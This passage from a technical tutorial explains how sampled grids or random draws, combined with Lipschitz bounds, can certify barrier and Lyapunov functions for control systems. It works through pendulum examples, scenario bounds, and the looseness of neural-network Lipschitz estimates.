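A covering argument can check that f maps the box [−R, R]^n into itself, meaning that every coordinate of f(x) lies between −R and R. Each coordinate of f(x) changes by at most L_f times the change in x, so it is enough that the coordinates of f(x_i) are at most R − L_f·τ in absolute value at every sample x_i. In the running example, the four samples have next states with coordinates ±1/4, and L_f·τ is about 0.35. These add up to about 0.6, which is below R = 1, so the same four samples also prove that f maps the square into itself.

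If some trajectories leave X, the engineer can try to certify a smaller region, such as the part of X where B ≤ 0. In continuous time a trajectory must cross the edge of X to leave, so it is enough that B is positive along that edge. In discrete time the state can jump over the edge, so the engineer needs to know that B is also positive at every next state outside X. Training gives no reason to expect this of a network.

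### Conditions that ask for some input

So far the controller has been fixed. A control barrier function instead requires that at each state there exists an input u for which B(h(x, u)) ≤ (1 − α)·B(x). The function to check is the smallest value over all inputs of

c(x, u) = B(h(x, u)) − (1 − α)·B(x).

Finding this minimum over a continuous range of inputs at each sample may be hard. If the engineer restricts the controller to a finite list of inputs, they can try each one. The covering argument then needs only one input u_i at each sample x_i with c(x_i, u_i) ≤ −Lτ. At any state x within τ of that sample, the same input gives

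c(x, u_i) ≤ c(x_i, u_i) + Lτ ≤ 0.

L is now L_B·L_h + (1 − α)·L_B, where L_h measures only how fast h changes with the state while the input stays fixed, so L does not include a controller's Lipschitz constant. The proof also gives a controller, which applies the input of the nearest sample. The proof holds even if this controller's input jumps from one cell to the next, because the input is constant within each cell.

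This proof does not cover a machine that runs a different controller, such as a trained network, because the network may choose an input that breaks the condition. To cover that case, the engineer must substitute the network into the dynamics and include L_π in the constant. Using a finite list of inputs can also make the check fail for a valid certificate, because at some state the full range may contain a suitable input that the list lacks.

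### Regions of attraction for a pendulum

Two early applications to learned systems used the one-step Lyapunov condition to estimate a region of attraction, the set of states from which a system returns to its resting state. Both used a simulated pendulum that a motor balances upright. The motor has too little torque to bring the pendulum back once it leans past a certain angle.

Berkenkamp and colleagues gave their learning algorithm a wrong model of the pendulum, with too little mass and no friction. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error bar to each prediction, used measurements to learn how the pendulum differed from that model. The controller was a network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units. The Lyapunov function was the expected future cost of running the controller, stored as a piecewise linear function on a triangulated state space. In each round, the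 algorithm updated the controller, found the largest level set whose grid points all passed the tightened check, and took its next measurement inside that set. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region of attraction, and the pendulum had never fallen during learning.

The experiment gives a weaker guarantee than the theorem. The theorem requires error bars that are correct at all states at once with high probability. These were too wide for efficient learning, so the experiment used narrower ones that are correct with high probability at each state separately. With thousands of grid points, the chance that at least one error bar is wrong can be much larger than the chance at any single point. Around the upright position, the guarantee also assumes that the initial controller already stabilises a small set of states.

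In that work, the shape of the Lyapunov function limited the region the check could certify. Richards and colleagues trained the function itself. They define V(x) as the squared length of a network's output and build the weight matrices so that the output is zero only at the origin. This makes V positive everywhere else, so only the decrease condition has to be checked at samples. In their pendulum example, the network had three layers of 64 tanh units, the controller was linear and fixed, and the time step was 0.01 seconds.

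Training alternated with verification. The algorithm took states just outside the certified level set, simulated them forward and labelled those that ended up inside it as safe. It then adjusted V to bring the safe states into the level set and ran the covering check again, going through the grid points in increasing order of V to find the largest level set that passed. After 18 updates of ten gradient steps each, the level set covered most of the true region of attraction, which Richards and colleagues estimated by simulating every state on a grid. This level set was larger than the regions they obtained with a quadratic function and with a sixth-degree polynomial. The polynomial was at a disadvantage because the method that produced it could not represent the torque limit.

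Richards and colleagues found that the decrease tended to fail near the origin, where V is flat. They gave violations a weight of 1,000 and divided each by V(x), so that states near the origin counted for more. This weighting can help V decrease there, but however V is trained, the grid points nearest the origin cannot have a slack of Lτ. Their certified regions therefore count as regions of attraction only if a separate argument covers the states around the upright position.

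## How is the required slack obtained?

The covering check requires a slack of Lτ at every sample, but ordinary training stops once c(x_i) ≤ 0, which may leave no slack. An engineer can get more slack by maximising it, writing it into the constraints, or continuing to train until the check passes. L depends on the certificate, so any change that adds slack may also raise the amount required.

Multiplying B by some k > 0, for example, only multiplies both sides of the check c(x_i) ≤ −Lτ by k. The important quantity is the ratio s/L, which is a distance. In the running example, it is (1/2)/(√2/2), or about 0.71, for every k.

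### Convex synthesis followed by a test

Nejati and Zamani (2023) choose the certificate by convex optimisation, in a method that Samari and colleagues restate in general form. The engineer picks basis functions p_1, …, p_r, such as monomials, and looks for coefficients q_1, …, q_r in

B(x) = q_1·p_1(x) + … + q_r·p_r(x).

At a sample x_i, a simulator supplies the next state f(x_i), so each p_j(f(x_i)) is a known number. The value c(x_i) = B(f(x_i)) − (1 − α)·B(x_i) is then linear in the coefficients, even if f is highly nonlinear and nobody has a formula for it. The program minimises a number μ, subject to every certificate condition being at most μ at each of its samples. This is a linear program. If its minimum is μ*, every sample has a slack of at least −μ*, and the covering check becomes

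μ* + Lτ ≤ 0.

The engineer runs this test after solving the program, because L depends on the coefficients it returns. The program also accepts random samples, but they give a different guarantee.

In the running example, take the basis functions 1 and ‖x‖², so B(x) = q_1 + q_2‖x‖², and limit both coefficients to between −1 and 1. Use the nine samples from the previous section: four for the decrease condition, one for the initial disc and four for the unsafe corner squares. By symmetry the program has only three distinct constraints:

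- decrease: q_1/2 − q_2/8 ≤ μ,
- initial set: q_1 ≤ μ,
- unsafe set: −q_1 − 1.62·q_2 ≤ μ.

The solution is q_2 = 1 and q_1 ≈ −0.997, with μ* ≈ −0.623. The resulting certificate is almost the original one, ‖x‖² − 1. The required slacks are 0.5 for the decrease, 0.5 for the initial set and 0.4 for the unsafe set. All are below 0.623, so all three conditions pass.

Samari and colleagues use the same covering radius and Lipschitz constant for every condition, taking the largest of the conditions' separate constants. Here that would require a slack of 2√2·√2/2 = 2, and the same certificate would fail. Testing each condition with its own constant and radius avoids this.

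The program needs limits on the coefficients, which Samari and colleagues' statement of it omits. Without them, if any B has slack at every sample, 2B has twice as much, so μ has no minimum. Even with limits, the program maximises slack rather than the ratio s/L, so it may choose a steep function that fails when a flatter one would pass.

The engineer can avoid this by putting L into the constraints. Let L_j be a Lipschitz constant for p_j(f(x)) − (1 − α)·p_j(x), the contribution of the j-th basis function to c. Then Σ|q_j|·L_j is a valid constant for c, and the constraint

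c(x_i) + τ·Σ|q_j|·L_j ≤ 0

is still convex in the coefficients. With similar constraints for the initial and unsafe sets, any solution passes the covering check, and no later test is necessary. The sum may be much larger than the true constant when the contributions of different basis functions cancel.

In the version where the barrier may rise by a fixed amount at each step, that amount is also a variable of the program. A larger permitted rise gives the decrease condition more slack but shortens the time for which the certificate guarantees safety.

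### Separate margins for safe, unsafe and decrease samples

An engineer can also set a margin for each condition in advance, instead of maximising one common slack. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) does this for barrier functions learned from recordings of an expert, such as a human driver. It builds on work by Robey and colleagues (2020) for systems with known dynamics. The 2021 method needs only models of the dynamics and sensors, with bounds on their errors.

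Their sign convention is the reverse of the one used so far: the barrier function h is at least zero on the certified set and negative outside it. The certified set must lie inside the region D, which consists of all states within ε of a recorded state. The recorded states are therefore an ε-net of D by construction. Around D the method places a thin layer of states that it labels unsafe, and it samples this layer with covering radius ε_N. It then looks for the smallest h, measured by a norm, that satisfies

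- h(x_i) ≥ γ_safe at the safe samples,
- h(x_i) ≤ −γ_unsafe at the samples in the layer,
- the barrier's condition on the motion, evaluated with the expert's own input, with a margin of γ_dyn at each recording.

If L_h is a Lipschitz constant for h, the covering lemma gives the margins. With γ_unsafe > L_h·ε_N, h is negative throughout the layer, and with γ_safe ≥ L_h·ε, it is at least zero within ε of every safe sample. The margin γ_dyn serves the same purpose for the condition on the motion. Lindemann and colleagues use a local constant for each sample, which can lower the required margins where h is flat. The recording also includes the expert's input at each sample, which shows that a suitable input exists there. If h is linear in its parameters, the problem is convex under mild assumptions.

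The margins for safe and unsafe samples can conflict. The layer touches D, so some safe sample lies within ε + ε_N of an unsafe one. Between the two, h must fall by γ_safe + γ_unsafe, which requires

L_h ≥ (γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/(ε + ε_N).

If the margins are too large, no function can satisfy both constraints and still have a small enough Lipschitz constant for the covering lemma. Lindemann and colleagues therefore drop the requirement h ≥ γ_safe at safe samples closer than (γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/L_h to an unsafe sample. This leaves a buffer in which h can change sign, but shrinks the certified set.

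For example, let L_h = 1 and ε = ε_N = 0.05. Margins just above 0.05 are enough, and the buffer is about 0.1 wide. If the engineer sets both margins to 0.5 to be cautious, the buffer grows to 1. The edge of the certified set must then stay at least 0.5 rather than 0.05 away from every unsafe sample, although the proof doesn't require the extra distance.

### Training until the covering check passes

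Neural networks are not linear in their weights, so finding one with enough slack is no longer a convex problem. Anand and Zamani (2023), in *Formally Verified Neural Network Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems*, put the covering check into the training itself. They train a barrier network and a controller network together, using a simulator whose equations they treat as unknown but whose Lipschitz constants they assume. Their decrease condition is B(f(x)) ≤ B(x), which is the case α = 0. The algorithm has five steps:

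1. Choose the covering radius τ and upper bounds L_B and L_π on the Lipschitz constants of the two networks.
2. Compute L = L_B·(L_x + L_u·L_π + 1), where L_x and L_u bound how fast the next state changes with the current state and the input.
3. Place samples that cover the domain, the initial set and the unsafe set.
4. Train both networks and a number η. One part of the loss penalises every sample where a condition exceeds η. A second part, max(Lτ + η, 0), pushes η down to −Lτ. A third part keeps each network within its Lipschitz bound by means of a matrix inequality.
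5. Stop when every sample satisfies its condition with η, Lτ + η ≤ 0, and both Lipschitz bounds hold.

Because L_B is fixed in advance, the barrier network cannot gain slack by growing steeper without limit, and L stays the same throughout training.

The proof requires all the inequalities in the last step to hold for one fixed pair of networks. Anand and Zamani add up the loss over batches, but the weights can change between batches. A final pass over all the samples with frozen weights would check the inequalities for a single pair. That pass should also check directly that the matrices in the Lipschitz bounds are positive definite, because the loss uses the logarithm of their determinants, and a matrix with two negative eigenvalues can still have a positive determinant.

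Their case study is an inverted pendulum with a time step of 0.01 seconds. The angle and angular velocity both range from −π/4 to π/4. Trajectories start with both between −π/15 and π/15, and neither may leave the range from −π/6 to π/6. The barrier network has one hidden layer of 20 units, and the controller has one of 5. With L_B = 2, L_π = 22, L_x = 1.1 and L_u = 0.01, the formula gives L = 4.64. The paper reports 4.2, which omits the controller's term. With L = 4.64 and a covering radius of 0.00016, the required slack is about 0.00074. Training reached a slack of 0.00076, so the check passes with either constant, but by only 0.00002 with the correct one.

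Generating the data took 7 seconds, and successful training runs averaged 15 minutes on a laptop processor. Anand and Zamani do not report the number of samples, but a square grid with this covering radius needs about 48 million points, a large number for a system with two state variables and networks this small.

### Slack at an equilibrium

Like the Lyapunov decrease condition, B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) has no slack at an equilibrium. Anand and Zamani note that training may therefore never converge, and they suggest removing a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium from the samples. If the pendulum's closed loop has an equilibrium in the domain, they must have removed such a neighbourhood in the case study, because a sample within 0.00016 of the equilibrium has a slack of at most 0.00074, which is less than the 0.00076 they report for every sample.

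They say the removal loses no generality, but it leaves some states unchecked. From a state within ρ of x*, the next state lies within L_f·ρ of x*, where B is at most B(x*) + L_B·L_f·ρ. If this bound is zero or less, a trajectory cannot pass from the removed neighbourhood to a state where B is positive, which completes the safety proof. The check takes one evaluation of B, at x*.

Choosing α > 0 avoids the problem when B(x*) is negative. At the equilibrium, the condition B(f(x)) ≤ (1 − α)·B(x) gives c(x*) = α·B(x*). In the running example this is ½·(−1) = −1/2, the slack that made four samples enough. This choice does not help with a Lyapunov function, because it must be zero at the equilibrium.

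### Later methods that end training with a proof

Samari and colleagues describe two successors that also combine gridded samples, Lipschitz bounds and training. Nadali and colleagues (2025) replace the penalty on violations with a mean-squared error, which smooths the gradients and makes training more stable. Kashani and colleagues (2026) train barrier functions to certify sets that trajectories never leave. Their method works for unknown systems and requires them to be only locally Lipschitz. Both methods give deterministic guarantees without a separate verification stage.

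The set-based training of Kranzlmüller and colleagues also needs no separate verification. They compare it with FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training a certificate and searching for counterexamples. FOSSIL often needed many such cycles, each with up to 1,000 passes over the training data.

### Why a fixed margin can mislead training

A simpler approach is to train with the loss Σ max(c(x_i) + δ, 0), where δ is a fixed margin, and run the covering check afterwards. If δ is smaller than Lτ, training can stop too early. Preciado describes this failure for a loop that returns the failed samples to the training set. Suppose c ≤ −δ at every state, but some sample has a slack below Lτ. The check rejects the certificate, but every sample the verifier could return already has zero loss. The gradient is zero, so the certificate does not change, and the loop can repeat the same rejection indefinitely.

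The running example shows that meeting a fixed training margin doesn't determine whether a certificate passes the check. With a single sample at the centre of the square, the check requires a slack of 1 and the sample has 1/2. A training margin of 0.1 gives zero loss, so training stops with a certificate that fails. With B/10 in place of B and four samples, the check requires a slack of 0.05 and the samples have 0.0625, so the certificate passes. The loss is still positive because the slack is below 0.1, so training would go on changing a certificate that already passes.

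One remedy is to base the training margin on the slack that the check requires. After each rejection, Preciado's algorithm sets the next margin to at least 1.3 times the current Lτ, which is more slack than the rejected certificate needed. The next check can still fail if the certificate can be scaled freely. With the single central sample, the new margin is 1.3, and the learner can reach it by multiplying B by 2.6. This also multiplies L by 2.6, so the check now requires a slack of 2.6 and fails again, and the next margin is 3.38. The learner can meet every new margin by scaling alone, in which case L grows without limit and the ratio s/L stays the same.

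Normalisation removes this possibility by dividing c by a positive quantity that grows in proportion to the certificate. Preciado's certificates are contraction metrics, which assign a matrix to each state, and he divides by the trace of that matrix. All scaled copies of a metric then have the same loss, so only a change of shape can lower it. Normalisation does not change whether a shape is valid, so one whose ratio s/L is too small still fails.

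Preciado's proof that scaling can go on forever applies to families of metrics that contain every larger copy of their members. The metrics in his main experiments include a fixed positive term, so their family generally lacks this property. He demonstrates endless scaling with a sequence he constructed and does not report an optimiser producing it.

### Controlled experiments on margins and normalisation

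Preciado tested both remedies on a system with two state variables on the square [−2, 2]². The fixed margin was 0.05. Preciado ran each setting 20 times with different random seeds, starting each run with 500 random training samples. After a rejection, the loop added up to 60 of the worst grid points, with five slightly shifted copies of each, and trained for up to 500 steps. It could repeat this retraining up to 12 times.

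| Points per axis | Loss | Margin | Certified runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,001 | not normalised | fixed | 20 |
| 2,001 | not normalised | coupled | 20 |
| 2,001 | normalised | fixed | 20 |
| 2,001 | normalised | coupled | 19 |
| 121 | normalised | fixed | 1 |
| 121 | normalised | coupled | 0 |

Neither remedy increased the number of certified runs on the fine grid. The fixed margin was already large enough there, so coupling had little to correct. Without normalisation, the coupled margin never rose above 0.05, so the two versions trained identically. The result was similar in a second experiment, on a damped pendulum with 401 points per axis, where the fixed margin certified all 20 runs and the coupled margin certified 19.

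With the fixed margin, 19 runs on the coarse grid stalled, as the theory predicts. Coupling stopped the stalling, but L then grew to more than 100 times its initial value in all 20 runs, and to nearly ten million times in one. Scaling cannot explain this growth, because the loss was normalised. The metrics changed shape in ways that increased the required slack faster than the achieved slack. Confining the parameters to a ball did not help, and again none of the 20 runs passed.

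The ratio s/L helps explain the difference between the grids. The coarse grid has a covering radius of 0.024, so a metric is certain to pass only if its ratio is at least 0.024. The 19 metrics that passed on the fine grid with normalisation and coupling had estimated ratios between 0.0016 and 0.0145. These are all above the fine grid's covering radius of 0.0014 but below the coarse grid's.

Checking the fine grid took little time in this experiment. In a typical round, training and checking four million points each took about half a second. With small neural networks and 64 million points, training took 1.4 seconds and the check took 11 seconds. Seven of the 20 neural-network runs ended with L growing out of control.

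### Refining the grid or training again

A certificate that fails a check may already be valid, and training it further may make it worse. An alternative is to freeze it and refine the grid. Preciado tried this with three metrics that had passed on the fine grid. He started with 121 points per axis and halved the spacing after each failure. The metrics passed at 481, 961 and 1,921 points per axis. He had selected metrics already known to be valid, so the test does not show how often refinement would make a rejected metric pass. However, the number of grid points needed can differ between valid certificates for the same system by a factor of four per axis, or sixteen in total.

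Training can also miss certificates that a coarse grid would accept. Preciado later proved that a constant metric in the family his algorithm searched, the diagonal matrix with entries 12 and 1, is valid on the whole square. The largest eigenvalue in its condition is about −0.082, reached at the left and right edges of the square, and L = 2√2 is a valid Lipschitz constant. On the grid with 121 points per axis, the required slack is 2√2·0.0236, or about 0.067. The metric passes because −0.082 is below −0.067.

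Its ratio s/L is about 0.029, twice the best ratio among the 19 learned metrics. The coarse-grid runs therefore failed because training did not find a suitable metric, although the family contained one.

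## If the samples are random, what does the guarantee still promise?

The covering check needs a known covering radius. A grid provides one by construction, but many data sets consist of states that someone drew at random, and a random draw can leave a gap anywhere. Depending on what else the engineer knows, passing a check on sampled states supports one of three statements, which Samari and colleagues set side by side:

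- With confidence 1 − β, the violation probability is at most ε. This is the scenario bound. It needs independent samples but no Lipschitz constant.
- With confidence 1 − β, no state violates the condition. This needs independent samples, a Lipschitz constant and some knowledge of the distribution that produced the samples.
- No state violates the condition. This needs a Lipschitz constant and a known covering radius.

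In *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) explain confidence in terms of repetition. If an engineer repeated the whole procedure many times with new data, the conclusion would be wrong in at most a fraction β of the runs. The engineer cannot tell from a single run whether its conclusion is wrong.

### Limiting the share of bad states

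Suppose the engineer fixes a certificate before drawing any samples. If its violation probability is more than ε, a single draw misses the states that violate it with probability below 1 − ε, and N independent draws all miss them with probability below (1 − ε)^N. The scenario bound therefore holds once (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, this takes 1,375 draws, regardless of the state's dimension.

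A certificate fitted to the samples needs more of them, because the fitting itself helps it to pass. For convex programs, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that N samples are enough if

Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N, i)·ε^i·(1 − ε)^{N−i} ≤ β,

where d is the number of variables in the program and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. With d = 1 this is the formula for a fixed certificate. The linear program in the previous section chooses two coefficients and the bound μ, so d = 3, and the count rises from 1,375 to 1,905.

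Raising the confidence takes few extra draws. For a fixed certificate, dividing β by a thousand adds only 687. Reducing ε takes many more, since N grows in proportion to 1/ε, and no finite number of draws brings ε to zero.

Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so Campi and Garatti's theorem does not cover a network fitted to the samples. The engineer can instead freeze the trained network and test it as a fixed certificate on new samples. If they test 100 frozen networks on the same new samples and keep one that passes, each test must use β/100, which raises the number of samples required from 1,375 to 1,833. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) divides β in the same way for problems that split into several convex ones.

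The samples must also be independent, but successive states of one trajectory are not. As Samari and colleagues note, each sample should come from a separate run, so the method mainly suits simulators.

### From rare violations to none

A Lipschitz constant rules out isolated bad states. If c equals Lr at some state x*, then at any state closer to x* than r, c has fallen by less than Lr and is still positive. A violation of depth Lr therefore fills the part of the ball of radius r around x* that lies in X.

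Let κ(r) be the smallest probability, over all centres x in X, that a random sample lands within r of x. If c reaches Lr at any state, a random sample violates the condition with probability at least κ(r). So if the violation probability is at most κ(r), c is at most Lr at every state.

The bump in the one-dimensional example has height 0.1 and slope 12, so r = 0.1/12, or about 0.0083. The violating states fill a ball of exactly this radius, and a uniform sample lands in it with probability 1/120. The general bound κ(r) is half that, because a ball centred at an end of the segment has only half its length inside.

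This still allows violations smaller than Lr. To exclude those, the engineer requires c(x_i) ≤ −Lr at every sample. The scenario bound, applied to c + Lr with ε = κ(r), then implies with confidence 1 − β that c + Lr is positive with probability at most κ(r). By the ball argument, c + Lr ≤ Lr everywhere, so c ≤ 0 everywhere.

The proof is shorter for a fixed certificate. Let x* be the state where c is largest. The engineer does not know where it is, but each draw lands within r of it with probability at least κ(r). If some draw x_i does, then c(x*) ≤ c(x_i) + Lr ≤ 0, so the condition holds everywhere. All N draws miss with probability at most (1 − κ(r))^N.

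*Worst-Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* (Kanamori and Takeda, 2010) bounded the size of the worst violation and its probability. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues extended the argument to uncertain quantities in general metric spaces, such as signals over time. *Formal Verification of Unknown Discrete- and Continuous-Time Systems* (Nejati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2023) used the argument to find barrier certificates for systems without a known model, including room heating, a jet-engine compressor and a DC motor.

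Nejati (2023), in *Formal Verification and Control of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, gives the procedure. The engineer picks N and β, finds the smallest ε that the scenario formula allows, solves the sampled program for its optimum μ*, and tests whether

μ* + L·κ⁻¹(ε) ≤ 0.

Here κ⁻¹(ε) is the radius r at which κ(r) = ε. It replaces τ in the grid-based test μ* + Lτ ≤ 0.

Nejati's proof compares the optimal value of the sampled program with that of the full program, which has a constraint at every state. A non-positive optimum of the full program shows that some valid barrier exists, which is enough to prove the system safe. The ball argument gives the stronger result that the particular barrier the sampled program returned is valid. An engineer needs this stronger result to use that barrier, for example to monitor the system while it runs.

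The slack is essential. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues give an example in which the largest valid value of a variable is 0, but the sampled program returns the smallest of N random draws. This minimum is positive with probability 1, so the solution is invalid no matter how many samples the engineer takes.

### The probability of a ball in a corner

For uniform sampling on a box, κ has a simple formula. Let V be the volume of the box and v_n the volume of the unit ball in n dimensions, so v_1 = 2 and v_2 = π. A ball that lies wholly inside the box has probability v_n·r^n/V. A ball centred at a corner has only one part in 2^n inside, and no other centre does worse. Hence, as long as r is no longer than the shortest side,

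κ(r) = v_n·r^n/(2^n·V).

On the box [−1, 1]^n this becomes κ(r) = v_n·(r/4)^n, or πr²/16 in two dimensions. Solving for the radius gives

κ⁻¹(ε) = 4·(ε/v_n)^{1/n}.

The exponent 1/n makes a small violation probability much less informative in high dimensions. If ε is 1 percent, r is 0.02 on the segment, 0.23 on the square and 1.4 in six dimensions, even though each side of the box is only 2 long. Halving r requires dividing ε by 2^n, which takes about 2^n times as many draws.

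The corner factor depends on the shape of the domain. Nejati also gives a formula for a domain that is a ball. The worst centres are then on its surface, where nearly half of a small ball lies inside the domain, so the factor is close to 2 instead of 2^n.

In *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021), Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues use r^n in place of κ(r). This is correct for a unit cube if distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. For Euclidean distance on the square [−1, 1]², r^n is about five times too large, so using it would give only about a fifth of the necessary draws.

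The scenario bound holds for any sampling distribution, even an unknown one, but κ depends on the distribution. If the density near one corner is a tenth of the uniform density, κ falls to a tenth and the engineer needs about ten times as many draws. For a Gaussian distribution on an unbounded space, κ is zero because balls far from the centre have almost no probability. Kanamori and Takeda also treat such unbounded cases.

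### A filter for a power network

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues applied their bound to a filter that detects cyber intrusions in a simulated two-generator power network. The filter's output should stay small during ordinary changes in load, so that the operator can set the alarm threshold just above it. Each random sample was a four-second load signal, and one random number between 0 and 1 determined its shape.

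Because one number determines the signal, κ is linear, with κ(r) = 0.142r. The Lipschitz constant was 0.02. The goal was to keep the output energy from exceeding the largest sampled value by more than 0.0005 under any load signal in the class, so r was 0.0005/0.02 = 0.025 and ε = κ(0.025) was about 0.0036. The filter had 55 coefficients, and the design problem split into five convex problems. At 99 percent confidence, the formula required 22,618 load signals.

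The Lipschitz constant came partly from numerical inspection, so the confidence level holds only if that constant is right. The number of signals needed also depends heavily on the signals having only one free parameter. With a second independent parameter of the same kind, κ would be quadratic in r and the filter would need hundreds of times as many signals.

### Initial sets, unsafe sets and noise

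The ball argument works only inside the set where a condition applies. In their 2021 safety-verification paper, Salamati and colleagues draw all samples from X. They multiply the initial and unsafe conditions by functions that are 1 inside the relevant set and 0 outside. They assume the products are Lipschitz, but a product usually jumps at the edge of the set. A tiny unsafe set may contain no samples, so the condition could fail throughout it undetected.

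As with a grid, one remedy is to sample each set separately, here giving each its own κ. Nejati samples only the decrease condition and requires the other two conditions to hold at every state. This is possible because those two depend only on B, whose formula the engineer knows, and not on the unknown dynamics.

If the system itself is random, its safety is also probabilistic. Salamati and colleagues use a non-negative barrier that is at most 1 on the initial set and at least λ > 1 on the unsafe set, and whose expected increase at each step is at most a. The system then reaches the unsafe set within T steps with probability at most (1 + aT)/λ. With a = 0 and λ = 100, for example, it stays safe over those T steps with probability at least 99 percent. The confidence in this bound is a separate probability, taken over the random draw of the data.

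The average rise is unknown, so it is estimated by running the system repeatedly from each sampled state. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that the estimate is far from the true average. If the variance is at most 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ takes 100 million runs for one state. Keeping the same failure probability across all N sampled states takes N times as many runs from each, because the union bound adds up the failure probabilities of the individual states.

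### The running example with random samples

In the running example with n = 2, the composition bound is L = 2√2 and the slack is s = 1/2, so every state must be within s/L ≈ 0.177 of a sample. For a certificate fixed in advance, κ(s/L) = π/512 ≈ 0.0061, and 2,245 uniform draws are enough for a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶. A convex program with three variables needs about 3,110 draws for the same radius, and it must also return μ* ≤ −1/2.

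Neither count covers a neural network trained on the same samples. For that, the draws must cover the whole square. Divide it into 256 square cells of side 1/8. The diagonal of each cell is √2/8, which equals s/L, so a sample anywhere in a cell covers all of it. N draws miss a given cell with probability (1 − 1/256)^N, which is at most e^{−N/256}. By the union bound they miss at least one of the 256 cells with probability at most 256·e^{−N/256}. This is at most 10⁻⁶ if

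N ≥ 256·ln(256/10⁻⁶) ≈ 4,957.

Once every cell contains at least one sample, the check is sound for every function with this Lipschitz constant, including one trained on those samples.

| Samples | Number | What a passed check proves |
|---|---|---|
| random, no Lipschitz constant | 1,375 | at most 1 percent violation probability for a fixed certificate, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ |
| random | 2,245 | no violation for a fixed certificate, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ |
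| random | 4,957 | no violation for any certificate with L ≤ 2√2, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ |
| grid | 64 | no violation for any certificate with L ≤ 2√2 |

The grid needs far fewer samples than random sampling does. It puts each sample at the centre of its cell, so its cells can be twice as wide, and it needs only 64 of them instead of 256. Random draws also land repeatedly in cells that already have a sample, so it takes about 19 draws per cell to be almost sure that every cell has one.

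### Measuring the gaps after the draw

Salamati and colleagues remark that tightening the sampled constraints brings β to zero. They cite a lemma by Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, but that lemma assumes the violation probability is at most ε, which random samples establish only with confidence 1 − β. No matter how tight the constraints are, all N draws could fall in the left half of the square and give no information about the right half.

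The engineer can remove the confidence level from the guarantee by measuring the covering radius of the samples they drew. In the 256-cell calculation, the only uncertainty is whether every cell contains a sample, and the engineer can check this by sorting the samples into cells. If every cell contains one, then τ ≤ s/L for certain and the ordinary covering check applies. On average, the last empty cell fills after about 1,570 draws, so an engineer who checks along the way can usually stop long before 4,957.

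They can also fill the gaps with samples they choose. After 1,000 random draws, about five cells are still empty on average, and one sample placed in each completes the cover. In low dimensions, they can also compute the exact covering radius, which is the largest distance from any state to its nearest sample. If they divide the box into regions according to which sample is nearest, the state farthest from its nearest sample is a corner of one of these regions.

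Once the engineer has measured the covering radius, the guarantee does not depend on how the samples were drawn. They need not be independent and can be successive states of one trajectory. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so in high dimensions a data set of ordinary size leaves most cells empty. The scenario bound may then be the only one of the three statements that the data can support.

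## How loose are Lipschitz bounds for neural networks?

When the certificate B or the controller is a neural network, the composition bound requires an upper bound on that network's Lipschitz constant. The easiest upper bound to compute can be more than a thousand times too large. Because the composition bound is proportional to L_B, overestimating L_B increases the required slack by the same factor.

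### The product of layer norms

Each layer of a feed-forward network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector, the bias. An activation function such as ReLU then acts on every entry before the next layer. The norm ‖W‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. Biases do not affect distances between outputs of a layer, and the common activation functions have Lipschitz constant 1, so a network with weight matrices W_1, …, W_K satisfies

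L ≤ ‖W_K‖·…·‖W_2‖·‖W_1‖.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with known constants, call this product "overly pessimistic". It is exact only if every layer stretches the same input change by the largest possible factor and no inactive unit removes any of that change. Successive matrices usually stretch different directions the most. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, analyse an idealised case where each matrix stretches one random direction far more than all others. The product then overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant by a factor of about π per activation layer, so it is about 100 times too large for a network with five matrices and four activation layers.

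A network with one input and two hidden units shows the effect. The block

g(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1)

clips x to the interval [0, 1]. Its slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and zero elsewhere, so L = 1. The first matrix is the column (1, 1) and the second is the row (1, −1). Each has norm √2, so the product is 2. But the first matrix only ever produces multiples of (1, 1), which the second matrix sends to zero. When both units are active, the output does not change at all.

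Clipping a number that already lies in [0, 1] has no effect, so ten of these blocks in a row still compute g and have Lipschitz constant 1. But the product of their layer norms is 2^10 = 1,024.

The grid formula m ≥ R√n·L/s implies that a Lipschitz bound k times too large requires k times as many cells along each axis, and so k^n times as many samples. A bound twice as large as necessary requires 4 times as many samples in two dimensions and 64 times as many in six. A bound 1,024 times too large requires about a million times as many in two dimensions.

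Bounds for trained networks can be just as loose as for this artificial one. Scaman and Virmaux fitted ReLU networks with 20 units per layer to a function of two variables. Because there were only two inputs, they could closely approximate the true Lipschitz constant by searching a grid for the largest gradient.

| Layers | Layer-norm product | SeqLip bound | Largest gradient found | Excess factor of the product |
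|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The SeqLip bound improves on the product bound. For each pair of neighbouring matrices, it uses the largest stretch that any combination of active units between them can give. For ten layers it is still 144 times too large. Trying every combination takes too long for wide layers, so a greedy search replaces it. The search can miss the maximum and return a number slightly below the SeqLip bound. That number is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and neither is the largest gradient found on a grid.

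### Exact constants

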